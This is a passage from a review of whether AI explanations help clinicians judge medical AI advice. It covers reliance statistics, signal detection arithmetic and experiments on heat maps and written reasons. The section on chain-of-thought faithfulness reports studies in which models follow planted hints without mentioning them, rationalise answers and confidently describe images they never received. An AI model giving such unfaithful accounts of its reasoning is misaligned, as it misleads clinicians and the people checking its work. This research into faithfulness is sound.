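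Experimenters can get closer to the test by varying something that doesn't affect whether the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had experience buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, and some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed with each other.

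Matching verdicts were therefore no reason to believe the AI, but people treated them as one. When the verdicts on a car matched, showing them to participants raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 63% to 75%. At least some of the extra agreement was ill-considered, though the experiment doesn't show which decisions were. The participants were not clinicians, but a doctor could make the same mistake on seeing that an AI's reading of the X-ray matches its reading of the notes.

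### How accuracy and accepted errors can rise together

In an invented example, 100 patients each have either pneumonia or heart failure, and the AI is right about 80 of them. With only two possible diagnoses, a clinician who rejects wrong advice makes the right diagnosis. The hospital then adds explanations to the AI's advice, and the clinician becomes more willing to accept it, perhaps because a stated reason makes it more persuasive.

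| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 60 (75%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct diagnoses, out of 100 | 72 | 76 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 35 points | 25 points |

With explanations, four more patients get the right diagnosis, though following the AI every time would have given 80 correct diagnoses. But the clinician also accepts 12 of the AI's errors instead of 8, which a hospital that measured only accuracy would miss. Her agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right. Without explanations, 60 of the 68 diagnoses she accepts are right, or 88%. With them, 68 of 80 are right, or 85%. The AI's diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right before she sees the case, so her approval now adds five percentage points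 of confidence instead of eight.

In signal detection terms, her $c$ falls from about −0.2 to −0.6, so she accepts advice much more readily. Her $d'$ also falls, from about 0.9 to 0.8, so she is slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. If only her readiness had changed, accepting 85% of right advice would have meant accepting about 54% of wrong advice, not 60%. The gap would still have shrunk, from 35 points to 31, so a smaller gap does not by itself prove that someone's discrimination has got worse.

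Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that an intervention can improve accuracy solely by making people accept more advice. Whether accepting more advice helps depends on how good the advice is. The explanations in the example helped with the better AI, but if the AI is right about only 60 of the 100 patients and the clinician's acceptance rates stay the same, they reduce her correct diagnoses from 69 (45 + 24) to 67 (51 + 16).

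The break-even point lies between these two cases. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Explanations raise acceptance of right advice by 10 points, which adds $0.10q$ to the clinician's accuracy. They raise acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points, which subtracts $0.20(1-q)$. The two effects cancel when

$$0.10q = 0.20(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The explanations improve accuracy if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time and reduce it if the AI is right less often. At exactly two thirds, a clinician who sees 300 patients gets 210 diagnoses right with or without explanations, but with them she accepts 60 of the AI's errors instead of 40. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that performance measures can miss a shift in how much evidence people require.

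The break-even point depends on how much each acceptance rate rises. If both rise by the same amount, it falls to 50%, so any AI that is right more than half the time will make its users more accurate. Among the car buyers, both rates rose by about the same amount. Those who saw the separate verdicts and written explanations as well as the overall verdict accepted more right advice (77% against 68%) and more wrong advice (65% against 56%) than those who saw only the overall verdict. The evidence for the second difference is weaker, because each person saw only about four wrong verdicts. The group that saw explanations was more accurate (67% against 62%) but hardly better at telling right advice from wrong.

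The calculation also assumes that the clinician accepts advice equally often from a good AI and a poor one. She might notice that the poorer AI makes more mistakes and become more cautious. With more than two possible diagnoses, rejecting wrong advice also doesn't guarantee a right answer. A clinician could correctly reject pneumonia and then diagnose COPD in a patient with heart failure.

Some wrong diagnoses also do more harm than others. A doctor who disagrees with the AI may order another test and discover her mistake, whereas a doctor who agrees may stop looking. If accepting wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even point rises to 80%, which is how often the AI in the example is right. The hospital would make four more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, but the total harm from wrong ones would be the same as before.

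## How an explanation can persuade without informing

In the invented example, explanations made a clinician more willing to accept advice and slightly worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. This can happen because an explanation can convince a clinician without giving evidence about whether the diagnosis is right.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the AI's output, plausible if its reader finds it convincing, and correct if it gives true facts about the patient that support the diagnosis. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

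Suppose a network gives the breathless woman's X-ray a high pneumonia score because the image came from a portable machine. Hospitals use these machines for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, and many such patients in the training data had pneumonia. If the software displayed "portable machine" as its reason, the explanation would be faithful, but it wouldn't convince a doctor, and it would be incorrect because a portable machine isn't a sign of pneumonia. "Three days of fever and a typical white patch" would be plausible but unfaithful, and also incorrect if the woman has no fever. The software might also display "blurred outline of the diaphragm on the right", which can be a real sign of pneumonia in the lower lung. That explanation could be correct even if the network didn't use the blurring and a junior doctor who couldn't see it wasn't convinced.

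A doctor can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, and whether it is correct by checking it against the patient, but she can't learn either way whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something, such as the image, the question or the reasoning itself, and see whether the answer changes.

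In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. A faithful explanation of the woman's result could leave out millions of multiplications, but it would have to mention the portable machine.

### What the reader adds to a heat map

A heat map doesn't show what the network responded to in the red area, so the reader has to guess. If red covers the white patch on the woman's lung, her doctor will naturally assume that the network responded to the patch. But it may have responded to the edge of a rib, or to a heart monitor wire lying across the same spot. Holm discusses this "interpretability gap", which leaves the clinician to "fill out the blanks". Because people tend to confirm what they already perceive, the clinician will probably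 assume that the network relied on the features she finds important.

The map is therefore most convincing to a doctor who already suspects pneumonia. She supplies the reason herself and then treats the map as independent confirmation, although nothing in it would show her if she were wrong.

Holm suggests adding text that names the features, for example "dense white area with air-filled airways running through it". That would narrow the gap if the AI had based its diagnosis on those features. But a language model might produce the same sentence only because radiologists often write it about pneumonia.

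### Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers often present these steps as the model's reasons. Of 35 medical AI papers that Barez and colleagues examined, 14 used a method or made a safety argument that depended on the steps faithfully showing how the model reached its answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by adding a suggested answer to the question. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US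 medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. Given a hint that named a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis in an earlier doctor's notes might have the same effect.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. When they let models generate more text, hints were mentioned up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to rely on hint tests alone, but the omission still matters to a doctor. If the model took "pneumonia" from her colleague's note, its answer is not a second opinion, and she can't tell that from an explanation that cites only the X-ray.

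Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the evidence for each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the steps were often rationalisations, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a patient has a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in one lung, a good doctor would still diagnose pneumonia if any one of those findings were missing.

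In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered clinical details in exam questions, such as changing "mild" to "severe". In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 73% of these changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form, a small Llama model kept writing about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after nearly all the changes they reviewed, so an unchanged answer was not necessarily an error. The 73% figure alone doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, since a model that didn't use a detail would be right to leave it out of its reasons. The stronger evidence is that the models were just as accurate when the researchers corrupted their reasoning or didn't ask for any.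 However, most of the models were small or old.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose patients from missing medical images, including chest X-rays, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists on a standard test by exploiting patterns in the questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from genuine ones. If the breathless woman's X-ray failed to upload, her doctor could receive a fluent description of a white patch even though the model had no image.

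Models may also fail to use an image they do receive. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, replaced medical images at random. In 38% to 43% of responses, small models made claims about what the image showed but gave the same answer when they received a different one. Some of the replacement images may have had the same correct answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided this problem by swapping in another patient's X-ray with the opposite correct answer. Of five models that took both an image and a question, three clearly used the image, but even they kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap. One model answered "yes" to every question. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer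 for different images and supported it with contradictory descriptions, at least one of which was invented to fit the answer.

A correct answer can also come with an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that the reasoning behind correct clinical answers was often less faithful than the reasoning behind incorrect ones.

Training a model to reason at length seems to make its explanations more faithful, but not reliably. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1, which had this training, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written steps may also be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs them to reach the answer. Newer versions of the commercial models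 in these tests may do better or worse.

### Why a reader might be convinced

Researchers have proposed several ways an explanation could persuade a doctor whether or not it is faithful or correct. Most have not been tested directly in medicine.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers mistake the form of reasoning for understanding. A text that begins "First, I identify the relevant findings" sounds like a colleague thinking aloud, so the reader may assume that the model has thought about the patient. The paper includes no experiment, but it cites research suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random.

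An explanation may also change how a doctor sees ambiguous evidence. Many X-rays contain faint grey areas that could be infection, fluid or overlapping tissue. A doctor who reads "consolidation in the right lower lung" may see a solid patch where she previously saw only haze. If so, looking at the image again wouldn't protect her from a wrong explanation, because the explanation would have influenced what she saw. Testing this would require doctors to mark what they see before and after reading the explanation, because a change in diagnosis alone could mean only that they trusted the software.

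Precise measurements and correct terminology may make software seem expert to a doctor, although a language model can produce both without being given an image. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Cabitza and colleagues (2023), in *Painting the Black Box White*, asked 44 cardiologists and trainees in Siena to read heart tracings (ECGs) with advice and written explanations from a simulated AI. Those who rated the explanations more highly also trusted AI more at the end and changed their diagnoses more often after reading them. But this is a correlation, and doctors who were less sure of their own readings might have trusted AI more and changed their diagnoses more often anyway.

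An explanation can also make checking seem unnecessary. If the software has already listed the fever, the white cell count and the patch, the doctor may feel that somebody has examined the evidence. Lack and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against its source. That fits this idea, but someone looking up a film's release date has less reason to check than a doctor choosing a treatment.

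Finally, reasons may make it even easier to forget a diagnosis that a ranked list omits, because they make the list look complete. A doctor who carefully weighs the reasons for and against pneumonia, heart failure and COPD may never consider a clot in the lung. This is a conjecture, but an experiment could test it by giving doctors the same list with and without reasons and counting how often they suggest a diagnosis that isn't on it.

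### The white-box paradox

Developers add explanations to make a "black box" transparent. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for the risk that these explanations cause new errors. An explanation that is clear, relevant and reassuring is good by most standards, but those qualities can also lead a doctor to accept wrong advice. Cabitza's group compares such explanations to painting a black box white, which leaves it opaque.

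Doctors may not recognise a bad explanation, which makes the paradox more serious. In the Siena experiment, a cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. The readers rated these about as highly as the correct ones for clarity, appropriateness and usefulness. The study was small, and a cardiologist's deliberate errors may be more convincing than a machine's. Still, the result suggests that doctors' satisfaction should not be used as evidence that explanations are good.

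An explanation can also make correct advice seem wrong, as the strange heat map did when it led a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis of pneumonia. Cabitza and colleagues saw signs of this when a misleading explanation accompanied correct advice, but the pattern was too weak to be conclusive.

A faithful explanation can fail to persuade if it is unfamiliar. Cabitza and colleagues mention an AI that used ECGs to predict subtypes of long QT syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder. Doctors usually identify these subtypes by genetic testing. A faithful explanation of the AI's prediction might point to ECG details that no cardiologist has learned to read. A cardiologist could reasonably find that explanation unconvincing, and a developer who wanted her to accept the prediction would have a motive to replace it with a more familiar but less faithful one.

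### When an explanation should help

An explanation should improve a doctor's decisions when it lets her check the advice, with little effort, against evidence she can assess herself. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help people only to the extent that they make an AI's answer easier to verify. The check must also be likely to give a different result if the advice is wrong.

Suppose, as before, that software flags 340 breathless patients as having pneumonia and is right about 270 of them, or 79%. Its explanation cites a fever each time, and the doctor checks every patient's temperature, which takes about a minute each. If 80% of the patients with pneumonia have a fever and 20% of the others do, she will find a fever in 216 patients with pneumonia and 14 without it. The diagnosis is therefore right in 94% of the patients whose fever she confirms. It is right in only 49% of the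 110 with no fever, so she knows to investigate them further.

Now suppose the explanation is a heat map, and red covers a white patch in 90% of the correct flags and 90% of the false ones. The diagnosis is right in 79% of the patients with such a map, the same as before the clinician looked at it, so although the map may make her more confident, it gives her no reason to be.

Some heat maps do let a clinician check the diagnosis. If one marks a small rib fracture that a radiologist has overlooked, she can look at the spot and see the crack. A junior doctor might not be able to, so whether an explanation is checkable depends partly on who reads it. It also depends on time, since four pages of reasoning may contain only verifiable facts and still take longer to check than making the diagnosis from scratch.

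An explanation could help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if it misdescribes how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. They warn that such an explanation could also encourage too much trust and mask systematic errors.

An explanation can also mislead by including only the facts that favour the diagnosis. The woman's fever and raised white cell count may be real, but the explanation omits her swollen ankles. Her doctor needs evidence that distinguishes pneumonia from heart failure, such as a blood test for strain on the heart. Cabitza and colleagues also want systems to support the doctor's own reasoning, for example by estimating how likely the advice is to be right and showing how closely the patient resembles those in the training data.

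### Whether to require explanations

Holm distinguishes two positions on when a clinician may use the output of an AI too complex to understand. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she has access to an explanation that lets her understand why the AI produced that output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. The two views conflict when a system has an excellent record but offers no explanation.

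Holm cites the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in support of validation. Like the Tübingen essay, they compare AI with treatments that doctors accept because trials have shown they work, even if nobody knows how. Ghassemi and colleagues want equally rigorous evidence, from many different populations, that AI improves patients' outcomes and doesn't disproportionately harm marginalised groups. Lunde's review suggests that very few cleared devices meet this standard.

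Supporters of validation can still find explanations useful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, reporting on a talk by Ghassemi, says explanations should help people audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. An engineer who examined hundreds of maps might discover the portable-machine problem, though the woman's doctor would learn very little from one map.

Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn against making explanations compulsory. Because many medical devices are black boxes, requiring explanations would in practice mean adding post hoc ones, which may not give the actual reasons for an output. The result is a false impression of understanding the software better, or "ersatz understanding", a phrase quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

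Holm replies that an explanation can be inexact and still be genuine. The ideal gas law simplifies how gases behave, yet it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. A simplified account of a network might likewise help people understand the network. But scientists have tested the gas law and know where it fails, and Holm accepts that explanations of AI do not yet meet that standard. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends the field against its critics.

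Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, whose authors include Ghassemi, doubt that explanations produced after the fact can ever meet that standard. They argue that if a second model matched the black box completely, people could understand the black box directly and wouldn't need the explanation. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness. They propose that experts instead test the AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their argument is strongest against claims of complete faithfulness. By Barez and colleagues' definition, an explanation can leave out most of the computation and still be faithful, and researchers can test whether the causes it names really affect the output.

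Holm's other reply is that patients who share in a decision are owed reasons, as the breast cancer example showed. This supports giving reasons for a treatment, but those reasons needn't describe the software's computation. A doctor can explain why an operation suits a patient by discussing her tumour, the alternatives and trial results.

Validation shows a doctor how often the software is wrong in patients like hers, but not whether it is wrong about this one. An explanation she can't check doesn't show her that either, yet a rule that merely required an explanation could be satisfied by one like this, such as a red patch on an image. A more useful rule would require software to show the findings for and against its diagnosis in a form the doctor can compare with the patient. In autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease, no clinician is there to use an explanation of a negative result,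 so the patient's protection depends on validation and on monitoring the system afterwards.

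## Experiments on explanations and clinicians' decisions

In 2023, regulators hoped that clinicians who could see an AI's reasons would notice when those reasons were bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment on acute respiratory failure with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Without AI, these clinicians diagnosed the cause correctly about 73% of the time. They then assessed further patients with help from two kinds of model. One kind was reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased the other, for example to give a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction.

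With the reasonably accurate model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by 4.4 points when they also saw a heat map, according to the University of Michigan. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points without heat maps. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a fall of about nine points with them. The maps therefore reduced the loss by only about two points, even though they highlighted low bone density, which hospital clinicians know doesn't cause pneumonia. The clinicians may not have realised that the colours showed what the model had relied on, or they may have read the prediction and ignored the map.

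This experiment compared a fairly good model with a bad one, and even the good one sometimes made mistakes. Later experiments separated cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong, which is a better test. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, so any increase in agreement would have looked like an improvement.

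Heat maps may also add little when the AI performs well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

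### Written explanations and wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues compared heat maps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was correct on 70% of them. The AI's suggestion, such as "pneumonia", appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Participants then said whether the suggested finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

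Over all 80 X-rays, the type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI was wrong but its text was relatively correct, participants agreed with it 10.1 points more often than when they saw no explanation. Text can contain correct information even when the AI is wrong, for example by accurately describing a grey area in the lung but attributing it to the wrong disease.

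Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate, on average, than the AI with text, though the same network made all the suggestions.

Members of the public reacted to text in a similar way. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with an AI that was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw a heat map, similar cases or a written explanation. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a language model that can take in images. It was given another network's prediction and wrote a justification for it, so it had no way to report what had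 produced the prediction.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar cases | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves did not match. GPT-4V's explanations seldom contained completely invented signs. More often, they included a standard warning sign that was only partly or unclearly visible in the photograph. Because the AI was usually right, the public's overall accuracy still rose, from 69.7% to 75.8%.

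In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that a wrong model hurt people's performance more than a right model helped it. The figures support this, but wrong advice also had a larger possible effect. If people working alone would have judged about 70% of the photographs correctly, both where the AI was right and where it was wrong, right advice could raise their accuracy by at most 30 points and wrong advice could lower it by up to 70. On that assumption, written explanations produced about 45% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss, compared with 29% and 21% for predictions alone. This calculation is rough, because the photographs the AI misjudged may also have been harder for people. It suggests that the explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, not that they made people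 worse at telling the two apart.

Medical students responded similarly when choosing drugs. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each. The students chose the best of five medicines for each case, which the paper calls a diagnostic decision. They estimated how likely each medicine was to be correct, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and then revised their answers. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

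Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the study, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report 4.3 and 4.6 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain, though the directions are the same. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy more when the students saw the AI's uncertainty as a split such as "70% B, 30% A" (6.6 points) than when they saw a single recommendation (3.1 points). Khanna and colleagues think the explanation resolved the doubt that the percentages had raised.

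### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for an average of six years. Their task was harder than the public's. They looked at photographs of skin diseases, such as eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, and typed in up to three diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians seemed to resist its wrong advice, since their accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points when it was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall.

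But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong AI predictions could not lower their accuracy much. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, for a total of 300 to 400 decisions. If they were as accurate on these photographs as on the others, they would have got only 35 to 45 of those decisions right without AI, or about ten for each type of display. The number would be even lower if the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for physicians.

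Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose she first thinks a Lyme disease rash is ringworm, then accepts the AI's diagnosis of eczema. She has over-relied on the AI, but her accuracy is zero before and after. To learn whether physicians resisted wrong advice, researchers would need to count how often the physicians' final answers matched the AI's errors.

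The physicians also failed to use much of the AI's correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but it would have been right about 79% of the time if they had copied the AI. At least one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases, so many apparently listed the AI's answer second or third. They may therefore have stayed steady when the AI was wrong because they were generally reluctant to put its answer first, not because they were good at spotting its errors.

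Written explanations did not overcome this reluctance. Physicians who saw them improved by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for those who saw only the prediction, though this difference could be due to chance. The explanations did give physicians a better idea of which diagnoses to doubt. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

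Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and more of them were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. This is better evidence for a protective effect of expertise than a comparison with the public, since students and physicians had the same task. But whether someone counts as deferential depends partly on skill. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 69% to 78% chance of being wrong on all of the two or three photographs where the AI's advice was wrong, and so of counting as deferential.

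### When the AI goes first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In the human-first groups, people made a diagnosis, saw the advice and then reconsidered. In the AI-first groups, they saw the advice with the photograph and later made a second decision with the advice hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either the public or physicians.

Seeing the AI's diagnosis first may have made more participants defer to it. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations. However, dividing 153 physicians among four displays and two orders leaves about 19 in each group, so a 19-point difference amounts to fewer than four people. Xu and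 colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their experiment gives that advice some support, but much less than the "clear evidence" they claim.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning exposes errors

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways a language model can explain a diagnosis. The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 real patients, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a standard answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The standard answer averaged 63 words and often restated the case, so it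 gave more than a diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the standard answer and 2.5 points higher with the ranked list, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors.

The acceptance rates don't support this conclusion. Radiologists accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. With the standard answer, they accepted 30.6% when the explanation was also wrong and 25.0% when the explanation was right. If step-by-step reasoning had exposed errors better, radiologists should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses with it. Instead, they accepted more right diagnoses that came with faulty explanations, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning compared with 81.2% with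 the standard answer.

The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It diagnosed 80% of the 20 cases correctly, compared with 75% for the standard answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on the ranked list. The step-by-step group therefore saw one more correct diagnosis than the standard group. Radiologists accepted about 90% of correct advice and about 30% of wrong advice, so they could have been right in at most about 70% of the cases where the advice was wrong. At those rates, the extra correct diagnosis would account for between 1 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups.

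Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group was still ahead. But when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with standard answers. They note that the second check removes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. With only 20 cases, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from better advice.

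When the first diagnosis on a ranked list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer 63.3% of the time if its explanation was right and 80.0% of the time if its explanation was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list look complete. For a woman whose eye melanoma had spread to other organs, the list began with metastatic carcinoma, another kind of cancer, and didn't include melanoma, which the step-by-step output named. But the lists were wrong in more cases than the other outputs were, and those errors may have been more believable, so the high acceptance rate may not be due only to the format.

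### Explanations designed to mislead

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet started their main hospital placements, to three groups of 37. All answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw correct AI explanations, one saw misleading ones and one saw none. The researchers deliberately made the misleading explanations wrong but plausible, often by drawing a false conclusion from true premises.

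In *Study* (Solan, 2026), the students answered 23% of questions correctly with correct explanations, 9% with misleading ones and 21% with none. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence about equally, from 1.42 to 1.90 or 1.92 on a three-point scale. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Unlike the experiment on skin diseases, this one measured how often students chose the specific wrong answer that the AI's explanation supported. That answer made up 70% of wrong answers in the group given misleading explanations, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose it, against 18% of those who saw no explanation. This is direct evidence that the explanations steered students towards particular errors and did not merely confuse them.

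The trial can't show what the explanations added to the advice, because the control group had no help from AI, as Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. A wrong answer without reasons might also have misled many of the students.

The questions were also far too hard for the students. If each question had five options, guessing would have scored 20%, about what the control group achieved. Correct explanations also helped surprisingly little. In the misleading group, about 64% of all answers were the error that the explanations promoted, so if students had followed correct explanations as readily, they would have scored far more than 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an answer. Until someone explains this difference, the trial is weak evidence that wrong explanations influence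 students more than correct ones.

### Adding more information

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), more detailed explanations did not consistently improve clinicians' trust or accuracy. The 28 clinicians judged whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or cancer, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was 81% accurate. They saw four versions of the advice, each with ten images. The first gave only a classification, and the next three added, in turn, probabilities, the tumour's location, and areas of high and low confidence within that location.

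Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have hidden an effect of the explanations. With an AI that is right 81% of the time, each clinician would see only about two errors in ten images, too few to show whether a particular version helped that clinician catch them.

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues on used-car prices had more participants, but none took part as a clinician. Explanations alone raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Showing the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications did not change decisions when those verdicts disagreed. If doctors behave the same way, showing them a conflict between the X-ray and the notes won't necessarily make them more careful.

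### Right advice that people rejected

Most of these experiments tested whether explanations make people accept wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues also provide direct evidence that an explanation can lead people to reject right advice. In their experiment, anyone who gave a wrong answer when the AI was right had denied a finding that was present. For one X-ray, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid entering the lungs), but radiologists rated its explanations poorly. Participants were less accurate on this X-ray with an explanation than without one.

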